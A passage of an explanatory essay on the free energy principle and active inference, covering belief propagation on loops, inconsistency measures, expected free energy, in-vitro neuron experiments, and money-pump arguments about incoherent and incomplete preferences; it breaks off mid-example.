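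Beliefs can satisfy this constraint and still be impossible to combine. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy share a house, and each is either upstairs or downstairs. Ann and Bo have quarrelled, and so have Bo and Cy. Each quarrel by itself makes the pair nine times as likely to be on different floors as on the same floor. These two links form a chain, and message passing correctly gives each quarrelling pair a 0.9 probability of being on different floors.

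If Ann and Cy quarrel too, the links form a loop. Message passing now settles on a 0.9 probability that each pair is on different floors. These beliefs agree wherever they overlap, since each gives both of its housemates a 0.5 chance of being upstairs. But with three housemates on two floors, at least one pair must share a floor, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.7. Exact inference gives about 0.66 for each pair.

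The Bethe free energy does not show that the three beliefs are impossible. If each quarrelling pair lowers the energy by ln 9 when apart, no probability distribution over the eight arrangements of the house can have a free energy below −6.19. Yet the three beliefs have a Bethe free energy of −6.91. When the links contain loops, the Bethe free energy can fall below the lower bound on the true variational free energy.

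Message passing is exact if the links form a tree, meaning they contain no loops. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* notes that it sometimes gives very good approximations on networks with loops. However, *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) warns that the messages on such networks may never settle.

### Free energy as a measure of inconsistency

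In *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, Richardson (2022) gives an exact sense in which minimising F is a way of seeking coherence. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of probabilistic beliefs about variables, with a level of confidence attached to each belief. Unlike most probability models, it can contain beliefs that contradict one another.

For any probability distribution over all the variables, we can add up its KL divergences from the beliefs, weighting each by the confidence in that belief. The graph's inconsistency is the smallest total that any distribution gives. It is zero if a single distribution satisfies every belief. For example, if a graph contains only the observer's model and the fact that the street is wet, its inconsistency is the surprise, 0.892 nats.

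We can now add the observer's belief about rain, held with absolute confidence. If her belief in rain stays at 0.3, any distribution that respects both her belief and the observation must give probability 0.3 to a wet street with rain and 0.7 to a wet street without rain. Her model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.27 and 0.14. This distribution's divergence from her model is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.27) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.14), or 1.158 nats, which equals F. Richardson proved that, in general, F is the inconsistency of a graph containing the model, the belief and the observation, with absolute confidence in the belief.

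This also explains why F cannot be less than the surprise. Adding a belief to a graph never makes it less inconsistent, so the graph with all three parts is at least as inconsistent as the graph without the belief about rain. Richardson writes that the two graphs are equally inconsistent when the belief matches the model's distribution over causes. This must mean the posterior distribution, because setting the belief to the prior of 0.3 leaves F 0.267 above the surprise.

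The same account also covers precision. Richardson shows that the inconsistency between two bell curves includes a term equal to the squared distance between their centres, divided by a quantity that grows with their variances. For the bather's expectation and her sensors, this term is 1.6, the same value that predictive coding reached.

Revising a belief removes only the inconsistency that the belief contributed. When the observer's credence in rain reaches 0.659, the remaining 0.892 nats come from a conflict between her model and the wet street, which she cannot resolve by changing her credence in rain. The result also depends on her holding the belief with absolute confidence. If she held her credence of 0.3 with only as much confidence as her model, the inconsistency would be about 1.03 nats, which is less than F.

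The inconsistency score also doesn't determine which part should change. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that gives a low probability to a picture's label. Three different changes can reduce this inconsistency. Training changes the classifier to fit the label, and inference changes the label to fit the classifier. Changing the picture until the classifier accepts the label produces an adversarial example, an input altered to fool the system.

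Richardson's result also applies outside Friston's theories. Richardson derives many of the standard scores used to train machine learning systems in the same way, including squared error and cross-entropy (the average surprise of the correct answers). An ordinary image classifier therefore also reduces an inconsistency during training. It seems possible to express any score as an inconsistency with some contrived assumptions, so we learn little about how a system works just from knowing that it reduces one.

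The measure covers only the parts of the graph, which is its main limitation for the question of whether agents need coherence. The observer can hold exactly the right belief about rain and still have cyclical preferences or conflicting plans, and neither fault affects this F. A bigger graph could include these faults, but Samiei and colleagues note that measuring a graph's inconsistency is NP-hard in general. Their method focuses on one part of the graph at a time and adjusts whatever the system can control there. They list belief propagation as a special case. They acknowledge that a narrow focus can miss inconsistencies, and that fixing one can create others elsewhere in the graph.

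### Binding inferences into one world-model

In *A beautiful loop* (2025), Ruben Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria propose that consciousness involves binding separate inferences into one coherent world-model. In the housemates example, no single model of the house can give all three beliefs a probability of 0.9, so binding might take more than agreement between neighbours.

Closer to Truth's *Friston's Free Energy Principle and Active Inference* describes the proposal as a computational theory with three conditions for consciousness, including a world-model and a loop in which the system models its own modelling. *Awareness of being* explains the related idea of "epistemic depth", the degree to which a system recursively models its own capacity for knowing. According to *The Awareness-First Theory*, awareness arises in this framework when the system's predictions become available throughout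 its hierarchy of models.

This is a broader kind of coherence than the fit between one belief and one observation. But the hypothesis is about what makes a system conscious, and an intelligent system might not need to be conscious. It also concerns the system's picture of the world, which could be unified even if the system's preferences or intentions conflicted. Direct evidence for the hypothesis is still lacking. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* sets out two experiments that test an active-inference theory of consciousness against two rivals, but that theory differs from the hypothesis discussed here.

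### Free energy in cultured neurons

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether living neurons learn as free-energy minimisation predicts. The team, which included Friston, grew cortical cells from rat embryos in dishes fitted with 64 electrodes. The task resembled telling two voices apart at a noisy party. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 electrodes delivered pulses that depended on them. Half of these followed the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons received no feedback about which source was on.

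Each culture went through 100 sessions, each consisting of a pulse pattern every second for 256 seconds and then a rest. Over time, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning weakened this effect.

*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had examined whether recorded responses were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 study, Isomura and colleagues went further by making forecasts. They fitted a simple mathematical network to a culture's responses in the first 10 sessions. They had already shown that the quantity this network minimises is equivalent to variational free energy under a particular generative model. In this model, the neurons' activity represents beliefs about the sources, and their connection strengths represent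 beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses. The team then calculated how the connection strengths should change over the next 90 sessions if these strengths moved downhill on F.

In 30 untreated cultures, the method predicted connection strengths from a tenth of the sessions, and the error stayed below 4% up to the last session. The 4% is a ratio of squared quantities, so the typical error could be up to a fifth of the typical connection strength, which is still good for a forecast from so few sessions. The method also predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100.

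The team also tested the role of prior beliefs. In the simulated network, learning suffered when the prior probability of a source being on was 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5. Drugs that made the real neurons more or less excitable disrupted learning in a similar way. This fits the idea that a neuron's firing threshold acts as a prior, but the team tested only six cultures with one drug and seven with the other. Too much or too little excitability could also impair learning for reasons unrelated to priors.

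The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. Isomura and colleagues accept that the usual objection to the free energy principle, that it can describe any data, is arguably true, so they tested forecasts instead of just fitting a model to the results. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) likewise says that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, but that a specific generative model is. The successful forecasts therefore support this model of these cultures, and a failure would have counted against the model without refuting the principle.

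The forecasts also can't show that the neurons hold beliefs. The network's own cost function is equivalent to F, so someone could make the same predictions from its learning rule without mentioning beliefs or probability. The researchers estimated the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of network to the later responses, rather than measuring them directly, so errors in the network's assumptions could affect both the forecasts and the figures used to check them. The predicted responses are more independent evidence, but every session repeated the same sequence of pulses, so the forecasts for session 100 concerned patterns the culture had already received 99 times. The neurons could only adapt to the pulses, because their activity didn't affect which ones came next.

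## How expected free energy turns goals into predictions and selects actions

An agent that can act, unlike the neurons in Isomura and colleagues' dishes, can also reduce the mismatch between its model and its observations by changing what it observes. A bather who expects 36°C and feels 40°C can revise her estimate or run the cold tap. Active inference bases its account of goals on the second option, treating a goal as a kind of prediction and action as the way to make it come true.

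### Goals as probability distributions

A preference distribution gives a probability to each outcome an agent might observe, with higher probabilities for outcomes it wants more. In Levine's example, a creature's preference distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. A cold body is very surprising under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

These probabilities need not match what the agent thinks will happen. A hungry traveller might give 0.9 to a good meal and 0.1 to a bad one while knowing that most meals in this town are bad. The logarithms of these probabilities behave like utilities. Since ln 0.9 is −0.105 and ln 0.1 is −2.303, she values a good meal about 2.2 units above a bad one. Levine points out that one can write any bounded utility function over observations as the logarithm of such probabilities, up to an added constant.

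### Scoring an action

Variational free energy scores a belief once an observation has arrived. An agent comparing possible actions has no observation yet, so it scores what each action is likely to bring. If Q(o|a) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe after action a, and g(o) is its preference distribution, the expected free energy of the action is

G = KL(Q(o|a) ‖ g(o)) + (the average entropy of o once the hidden state is known)

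The first part is risk, the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. The other usual form is

G = −(the average of ln g(o) under Q) − (expected information gain)

Information gain is the KL divergence of the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation from its belief before it.

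Suppose the traveller can eat at a canteen or a new café. Every meal at the canteen has a 0.7 chance of being good, however well she knows the place. The café's cook is either excellent and makes only good meals, or terrible and makes only bad ones. Her credence that the cook is excellent is 0.7.

| | Risk | Ambiguity | −(average ln g) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0 | 0.765 |
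| New café | 0.154 | 0 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The chance of a good meal is the same at both places, but the café scores better because one meal there shows what the cook is like. The two forms give the same result because her uncertainty about the meal, 0.611 nats, is always the sum of information gain, the part that is informative about the hidden state, and ambiguity, the part that isn't.

The information counts even if she can never use it. Suppose a third restaurant is certain to serve a good meal, which gives it a G of 0.105. If her credence in the café's cook rose to 0.9, the café's G would be 0, so she would choose it over the certain good meal even on her last day in town. An expected utility maximiser with the same preferences would take the certain meal. As Levine explains, such an agent values information only for what it can later do with it, and the information term is a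 substitute that takes less computation than working out that value by planning.

The ambiguity term adds its own bias toward states that give clear observations. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a person who loses their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there.

### The T-maze

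A rat stands at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a punishment, and either arm is equally likely to hold the reward. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm does. Seeing the cue raises the rat's credence in the correct arm from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while staying in the centre gives it no information.

Trying an arm also shows the rat where the reward is, so gambling gains the same ln 2 of information as visiting the cue. The cue's advantage comes from the next move. Suppose the rat cannot leave an arm after entering it, and its preference distribution gives 0.665 to the reward, 0.245 to getting nothing and 0.090 to the punishment, which corresponds to utilities of 1, 0 and −1.

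| Plan | G, first step | G, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.82 |
| Gamble on an arm | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| See the cue, then enter the arm it shows | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.12 |

A rat that looked only one step ahead would be indifferent between the cue and the gamble. A rat can prefer the cue only if it considers plans in which its second move depends on what the cue shows.

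Proponents of active inference have used this maze to argue that their theory is better than expected utility theory. According to a 2022 chapter by Sajid, Friston and others, an expected utility maximiser places no value on the information and is indifferent between the cue and the centre. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, replies that this is true only of an agent that does not plan ahead. Gambling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Visiting the cue and then collecting the reward has an expected utility of 1, so an expected utility maximiser that plans two steps ahead also visits the cue.

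Da Costa and colleagues use a different maze, in which the rat can leave the wrong arm and collect the reward on its second move. Gambling brings a total of 2 or 0, and visiting the cue first always brings 1. An agent whose utility equals the reward is indifferent between the two plans. Kuhn points out that economists usually assume diminishing returns, and with a square-root utility the gamble is worth about 0.71 and the cue is worth 1. Da Costa and colleagues report that active inference chooses the cue here. That result must depend on how they define expected free energy, because the formula in the last section, with the preferences above, gives both plans the same value, 1.12.

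### Competing definitions

The traveller's preferences were about observations, such as tasting a good meal. Preferences can also be about hidden states, such as being in a café with a good cook. Risk is then the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Champion, Bowman and colleagues report in the 2026 version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature does not clearly identify one definition of expected free energy from which its several formulas follow.

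Champion and colleagues compare four formulas for expected free energy. The two given above are always equal when risk concerns observations. If risk concerns states instead, risk plus ambiguity is at least as large, assuming that the agent's predictions and preferences share one rule for how states produce observations. The difference disappears when each state always produces an observation that no other state can produce. The fourth formula rearranges the version with states. The version with states has a justification, but Champion and colleagues could derive only two of the four formulas from that version. They could derive all four from the version with observations, which nobody has rigorously justified.

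An agent with both kinds of preference can also have a goal that is incoherent by the standard of probability. In one of their examples, each of two states produces its typical observation 60% of the time, and the agent prefers to see the first observation 80% of the time. Even an agent that was always in the first state would see it only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preference over states gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. The 2024 version of their paper concluded that an agent cannot have arbitrary preferences over observations. The 2026 version limits this conclusion to agents that need both kinds of preference, and adds that ordinary programs using only one kind plan perfectly well.

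It is also unclear how expected free energy relates to variational free energy. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), the usual formula is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and several surveys adopt it as a definition without trying to justify it. Richardson's proof that F measures inconsistency among beliefs therefore does not automatically extend to G, so an agent that minimises G could be doing something other than removing inconsistency.

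Two recent papers narrow this gap. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) add "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which make informative observations more probable. Minimising variational free energy on the enlarged model then yields the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that the agent also needs a correction that turns ordinary inference into a choice of policy. In tests on three grid worlds, the complete method beat versions that lacked either addition. An agent can therefore use one kind of quantity for both perception and planning, but only after a designer has added the terms that produce curiosity and choice.

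### Predicting a movement in order to make it

Choosing to visit the cue still leaves the rat's legs to move. Most theories of movement have the brain send commands to the muscles. In active inference, the brain predicts what the senses would report if the movement were happening, and reflexes make the prediction true. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, uses the example of reaching for a pencil:

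1. The brain predicts the sight and feel of an arm stretching towards the pencil.
2. The eyes and muscles report an arm at rest, which produces a prediction error.
3. The brain reduces the precision it gives to this report, so the error does not correct the prediction.
4. The prediction reaches the spinal cord, where reflexes contract the muscles until their signals match it.

Without step 3, the brain would correctly conclude that the arm is still, and the arm would not move. Suppose the prediction puts the hand 30 cm forward with a precision of 1, and the senses put it at 0. If the senses have a precision of 4, the combined estimate is only 6 cm, so the reflexes have little error to correct. If their precision falls to 0.25, the estimate is 24 cm and the reflexes pull much harder. *A Duet for one* adds that the brain must at the same time increase the precision of the errors that drive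 the muscles. The brain lowers the precision only of the signals that would otherwise update its beliefs.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated a simple agent that could press on itself and feel pressure from outside. They gave it the prior belief that it was about to press. With strong sensory attenuation, it pressed normally. When they reduced the attenuation parameter from 6 to 2, the agent confidently inferred that nothing was happening, and the movement failed. They compare this with athletes who "choke" when they attend too closely to a movement they have practised for years.

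People do feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, which is why it is almost impossible to tickle oneself. In the force-matching task, a person feels a push and then reproduces it, either by pressing directly on their own body or by operating a robot. People press harder when they press directly, presumably because the push feels weaker. An older explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations its commands will cause and discounts them. But while people move, they also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly, and the same is true of touches that arrive up to 400 milliseconds before the movement starts. Brown and colleagues argue that a prediction based on motor commands could not explain why these touches feel weaker, whereas a general reduction in sensory precision would.

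Their simulation also reproduced the force-matching illusion. When they removed the attenuation and raised the agent's confidence in its other beliefs to compensate, the illusion disappeared, but the agent came to believe that an outside force was opposing it. People with schizophrenia judge the forces more accurately than others do, and some believe that someone else controls their actions. The match is suggestive, but the team built the model with these findings in mind.

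### Whether the mismatch is incoherent

While the arm is still at rest, the system maintains a large disagreement between its prediction and its sensory input until the world changes. An agent that removed every disagreement as soon as possible could never act this way.

Wiese argues that the brain misrepresents how reliable its senses are, since they are as good as they were a moment earlier. He compares this with other useful errors. A car's convex mirror makes objects look too far away, but drivers merely tolerate that error as a by-product of the wider view. The false precision estimate is itself useful, because the action depends on it.

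A false estimate can still be coherent. A system that wrongly takes its senses to be unreliable and therefore ignores them is coherent by the standard of probability, like the drone with the mislabelled map. In the arm example, the false estimate even gives a lower free energy. Half the weighted sum of squared errors is 360 when the system assigns its senses a precision of 4, and 90 when it assigns them a precision of 0.25. This decrease far exceeds the increase of about 1.4 nats that comes from assigning the senses a higher variance.

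People do not lose track of their limbs when they move, which is a difficulty for treating goals as predictions. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite evidence that people correct a reach in mid-movement when something unexpected disturbs it. To do that, the brain must represent both where the hand is and where it should go. Precision is "zero-sum" in these models, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, and a single state cannot represent both positions. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem, since people clearly monitor the consequences of their actions while acting.

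If the brain has two states and both are beliefs, then it believes both that the hand is at the pencil and that it is not, which is logically incoherent. There is no conflict if the state that represents the hand at the pencil is an intention. A woman can coherently intend to buy groceries while believing that she has not bought them yet, and that belief gives her a reason to set off.

McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, distinguish predictions from intentions by how an agent responds when they aren't met. If an agent only predicts that its arm will move left and the arm stays still, we expect the agent to change its prediction, but if it intends the arm to move left, we expect it to push harder. They propose the word "expectance" for the broader category that includes both. Their simulated agent lives in a ring of cells and tries to reach a particular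 spot. The same free energy formula can take either the agent's belief about where it is or its desire about where to be. They note that a program needs very little computation to keep the two separate. An agent can therefore use free energy for both perception and action while keeping its goals distinct from its beliefs about the world.

### Whether desires can be predictions

Some proponents of active inference go further and argue that brains have no separate desires. As Yon and colleagues describe this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future and therefore expects to press it. The philosopher Andy Clark, who defends a version of the view, thinks desires emerge from webs of prior beliefs. Supporters call the view a "desert landscape" because it replaces goals, drives and rewards with predictions.

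The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2018 that predictions lack the force to motivate anyone. I can predict that I will be late without being motivated to be late, so a theory in which some predictions drive action has to specify which ones. According to Yon and colleagues, critics such as Klein think this would require implausible assumptions about how many predictions are built into the brain, or how specific they are. Defenders reply that the brain can adjust precision flexibly, so that a prediction such as "I do not have low blood sugar" gets enough weight to produce eating instead of being revised to fit the evidence. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, similarly argue that the brain gives priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors".

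Yon and colleagues describe cases in which people's motivations don't match their beliefs, which is hard to explain if belief and motivation are a single kind of state. Some people with drug addictions expect no pleasure from a drug but feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something that they believe has no effect.

Giving priority to some predictions may explain why they move people, but it also brings back much of the old distinction between belief and desire. A prediction that gives way to evidence works like a belief, while one that resists evidence until the world changes works like a desire, even if we call both predictions. The mathematics of expected free energy also separates the two. Champion and colleagues insist that the preference distribution is not part of the generative model and should not share its notation, because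 what an agent prefers to observe generally differs from what its model predicts. If the traveller's predictions and preferences were the same distribution, her risk would always be zero.

For this reason, minimising expected free energy makes an agent choose actions whose predicted results are close to what it wants, rather than making its beliefs and desires agree in the way two beliefs should. An agent could also make its predictions and desires match by wanting whatever it expects, but then it would have no reason to do anything.

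### The dark room

If living things minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its senses. Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to seeing darkness at any moment and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among 16 street scenes. In a dark room her input never varies, so its entropy is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprise of 4.6 nats. In the street, where the 16 scenes are equally common, the entropy is higher, at 2.77 nats, but her average surprise is lower, at 2.78 nats, so she minimises surprise by going outside. Some animals live in caves,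 and Friston takes their models to predict darkness.

Thornton objects that this makes the theory too easy to satisfy. He imagines four robots that film football and all minimise surprise, but assign probabilities in different ways. When a patch of pink appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's outline, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, because the flag's texture is highly predictable to it. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If any behaviour minimises surprise under some model, the theory explains a particular behaviour only when combined with an account of where the model came from.

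Friston answers that evolution selects models too, and that only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment. Clark is not convinced, because many species survive in the same wood, and he doubts that free energy explains every important feature of a human mind. The dialogue ends without agreement. Friston accepts that it is a tautology to say that agents in unsurprising states are frequently in those states, but he thinks the principle also explains how they manage this.

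The reply also works only if the woman's expectations stay fixed. If she stayed in the dark room and her model learned from experience, darkness would become predictable and her surprise would fall towards zero. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior that natural selection can supply. Such a prior protects an animal only if the animal does not learn to expect thirst during a long drought. An agent that seeks agreement between its model and the world can therefore preserve a goal only if some of its expectations stay fixed whatever it observes.

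An agent that avoids the dark room may still not explore. The same paper treats avoidance and exploration separately, and expected free energy has a separate term for each. Preferences keep the agent out of the dark room, while information gain leads it to investigate what it does not yet understand.

### Neurons that play Pong

If neurons act to avoid surprise, unpredictable stimulation should work as a punishment, even for cells that have never had a body. Kagan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. The team, led by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and including Friston, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an electrode-covered chip and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong.

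Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture through the location and frequency of their pulses. Activity in other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons' only reward was the same burst from all eight electrodes, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and then the game restarted.

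The team analysed about 400 sessions of 20 minutes, including controls. Cultures playing the game had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, while controls without living neurons, or without information about the ball, did not improve in the same way. In another experiment, the team replaced the feedback with silence in some sessions and let the ball bounce back after a miss in others. Only the cultures with the full feedback clearly improved. The effect was small, and even the trained cultures missed often.

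Much of the published criticism was about the title. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci and colleagues argued that the results did not justify words such as "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan's team defended the term "sentience" in a reply. They had defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require any feeling.

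The design of the feedback is a more serious problem for the theory of free energy. The signal for a miss was unpredictable, but it also lasted 40 times as long as the signal for a hit and used twice the voltage. Neurons that changed their connections until strong stimulation stopped might improve at Pong without predicting anything. Success at the game also doesn't show that a culture compares plans, as an agent minimising expected free energy would. A better test would follow each miss with a signal that was just as long and strong but always the same. If unpredictability drives the learning, cultures given this signal should improve much less.

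## Whether incoherent preferences harm an agent, and whether active inference avoids them

An active inference agent ranks its plans by expected free energy rather than expected utility. Decision theorists have long argued that an agent whose rankings don't fit expected utility theory can lose money, or something else it values, and get nothing in return. If they are right, agents have a practical reason to make their preferences coherent, and active inference agents might be vulnerable to these losses.

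### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s exactly which preferences fit expected utility theory. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one prize.) Some utility function ranks all lotteries by expected value in the same order as the agent if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

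- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a lottery that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.
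- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.

People easily break these axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing whichever option the person picks, so independence forbids the switch. The economist Maurice Allais made choices like these famous. Someone who would refuse any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second chocolate bar breaks continuity.

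The theorem is not about harm. To show that breaking an axiom harms an agent, we need a further argument, usually a money pump.

### Money pumps

A shopper who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples has intransitive preferences. Suppose she has an apple and would pay at least 5p for any swap she likes. A trader gives her a plum for the apple and 5p, then a pear for the plum and 5p, then her original apple for the pear and 5p. She now has the same apple and 15p less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

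This pump works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. If she knows about all three, she can work backwards from the last one, which she would accept. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the apple and 15p poorer, and she would rather have the plum and be 5p poorer. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps the plum.

Gustafsson gives a version that works even on people with foresight. The trader announces three offers in advance, and the deal ends as soon as she accepts one:

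1. She keeps the apple but pays 5p.
2. She swaps the apple for a pear.
3. She swaps the apple for a plum.

If she reached the third offer, she would take the plum. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between a pear and a plum, and she would take the pear. At the first, she is choosing between paying 5p for the apple and ending up with a pear, and she prefers the apple. So she pays 5p for an apple that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in money don't affect her cyclic preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than a million dollars.

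A similar pump exploits the switch in the Allais case. Suppose a gambler has a two-in-three chance of surviving a draw, and if he survives, he tosses a fair coin for $3 million. His overall chance of winning is one in three. A trader offers to let him swap the coin toss for $1 million if he survives the draw. He knows he would accept, which would leave him with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and he likes that less than his original gamble. So he pays the trader a dollar in advance to withdraw the offer, although he could have turned it down later for free.

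Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent pays a fixed sum for a change in its prospects. The trader can make that change arbitrarily unlikely, but the agent always has some chance of getting something for its money.

Gustafsson answers the objection that money pumps would also count against faultless preferences. Suppose a trader offers a little more free money each time, forever, but takes it all back and charges a fee if someone accepts every offer. A person who always prefers more money seems bound to accept each offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that if she had foresight and expected to accept all the later offers, she would refuse the first, so rationality cannot require her to accept them all.

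Gustafsson argues that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to pay and get nothing in return in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He does not claim that traders who exploit such preferences are common. But the expected harm depends on how often an agent meets them. Working out consistent values for everything also takes time and effort, so an agent might lose less by making an occasional bad trade.

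### Agents that cannot compare some options

By 2023, writers on AI safety had often claimed, for about fifteen years, that certain theorems prove that any agent violating expected utility theory is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. That year the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two similar results are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that agents of a certain kind avoid dominated strategies only if they maximise expected utility. But it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

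Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, explains that preferences can be incomplete when a person thinks several utility functions are reasonable guides to a decision. If these conflict, the person may reach no overall judgement. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile if it gains a dollar. But a collector might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar.

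A trader could try to exploit this gap. The collector has the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album, then to swap back if she pays a dollar. She has no preference at either step, so she might accept both offers and lose a dollar. She can avoid this by following a policy Thornley suggests, which is never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg for the album, she won't pay a dollar to swap back.

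This policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can see all the offers in advance. She goes on to a second choice only if it includes something no worse than what she is giving up, and the policy allows her to take that option. The policy may rule out another option there because it is worse than what she gave up. She cannot prefer that option to the one that remains, because by transitivity the remaining one would then also be worse than what she gave up.

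Gustafsson had already designed a harder pump for people with preferential gaps. The collector again starts with the egg, and the deal ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. She keeps the egg but pays $1.
2. She keeps the egg but pays $2.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she should take the album, because refusing might lead her to pay a dollar for it later and can't get her anything she likes better. At the second, she then has a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. So refusing the first offer might cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg less $1. She plays safe and pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

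Thornley's policy also protects the collector from this pump. If she refuses the album for free, she won't pay $1 for it later, and if she refuses to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2. So if she refuses the first offer, she will get either the egg or the album for free, and she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and accepts that the pump would fail if rationality required this. But he argues that rationality doesn't require it, because only the options that remain should affect whether a choice is rational. By the fourth offer, the collector can no longer get the album for free, and she can't undo her earlier refusal.

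This argument shows at most that breaking the policy would not be irrational. The collector could still rationally follow it, because she has no preference between the options at the fourth offer. Thornley is asking what a capable agent is likely to do, and such an agent could follow the policy and avoid the loss. Gustafsson also holds that the collector should take the safe option even when she is certain she would later make the harmless choice. That is hard to accept as a claim about harm, since she would lose nothing by refusing the safe option.

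Thornley's objection does not apply to the shopper or the Allais gambler. Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms of transitivity, independence and continuity depend on completeness, but the money pumps against cycles and outright reversals do not. An agent can therefore have a good reason to remove cycles from its preferences without having the same reason to make them complete.

### Replies to Thornley

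Some forum replies debated whether "coherence theorem" is a reasonable name for a theorem that assumes completeness. One commenter proved that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Another commenter proposed completing a money pump by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction it required, since the agent would not object to any single swap. But the agent may still object to the whole sequence.

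A more substantial reply is that agents have a reason to complete their preferences. Suppose two friends share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second friend's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

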